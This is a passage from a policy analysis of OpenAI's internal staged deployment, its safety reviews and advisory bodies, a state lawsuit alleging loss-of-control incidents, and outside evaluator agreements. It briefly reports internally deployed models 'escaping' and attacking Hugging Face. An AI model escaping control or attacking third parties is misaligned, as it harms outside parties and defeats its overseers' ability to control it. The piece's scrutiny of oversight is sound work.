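The middle stage resembles Microsoft's practice of trying new Office features on its own staff, but the risks are different. OpenAI's employees can give a model access to the internet, Slack, the company's code and its internal systems, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The users are few and well known to the company, but the model may have more freedom than most customers would give it.

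People outside the cohort can still suffer harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that the public never had access to the versions involved in the Hugging Face attack. Hugging Face wasn't in any trial, and no limit on the number of customers would have protected it. For faults of this kind, a staged deployment has to begin inside the company, well before the first outside user gets access.

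At each review, OpenAI asks whether its combined protections are "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These may make its decisions more rigorous, but "sufficient", like "sufficiently" in the Preparedness Framework, leaves the company to judge how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI has been clearest about one part of a usable expansion criterion, who takes part in the decision, and much less clear about another, the threshold.

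The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, makes recommendations under the framework. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject them, and it also runs a company that earns money from releases. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. But OpenAI writes only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it isn't clear whether the group reviews every move between stages.

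California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet. OpenAI's costly pauses are some evidence against the claims, though the pauses came after the attack on Hugging Face.

In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They will examine models during training and internal use, with access to some of the same code, data and monitoring systems as OpenAI's researchers. Apollo, for instance, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details from the reports but can't demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable.

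The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The assessors can report that a safeguard is weak, but OpenAI still decides whether the model advances. Their reports would be more useful if OpenAI published the pass marks for its reviews in advance, because the assessors could then tell the public whether a model had met them.
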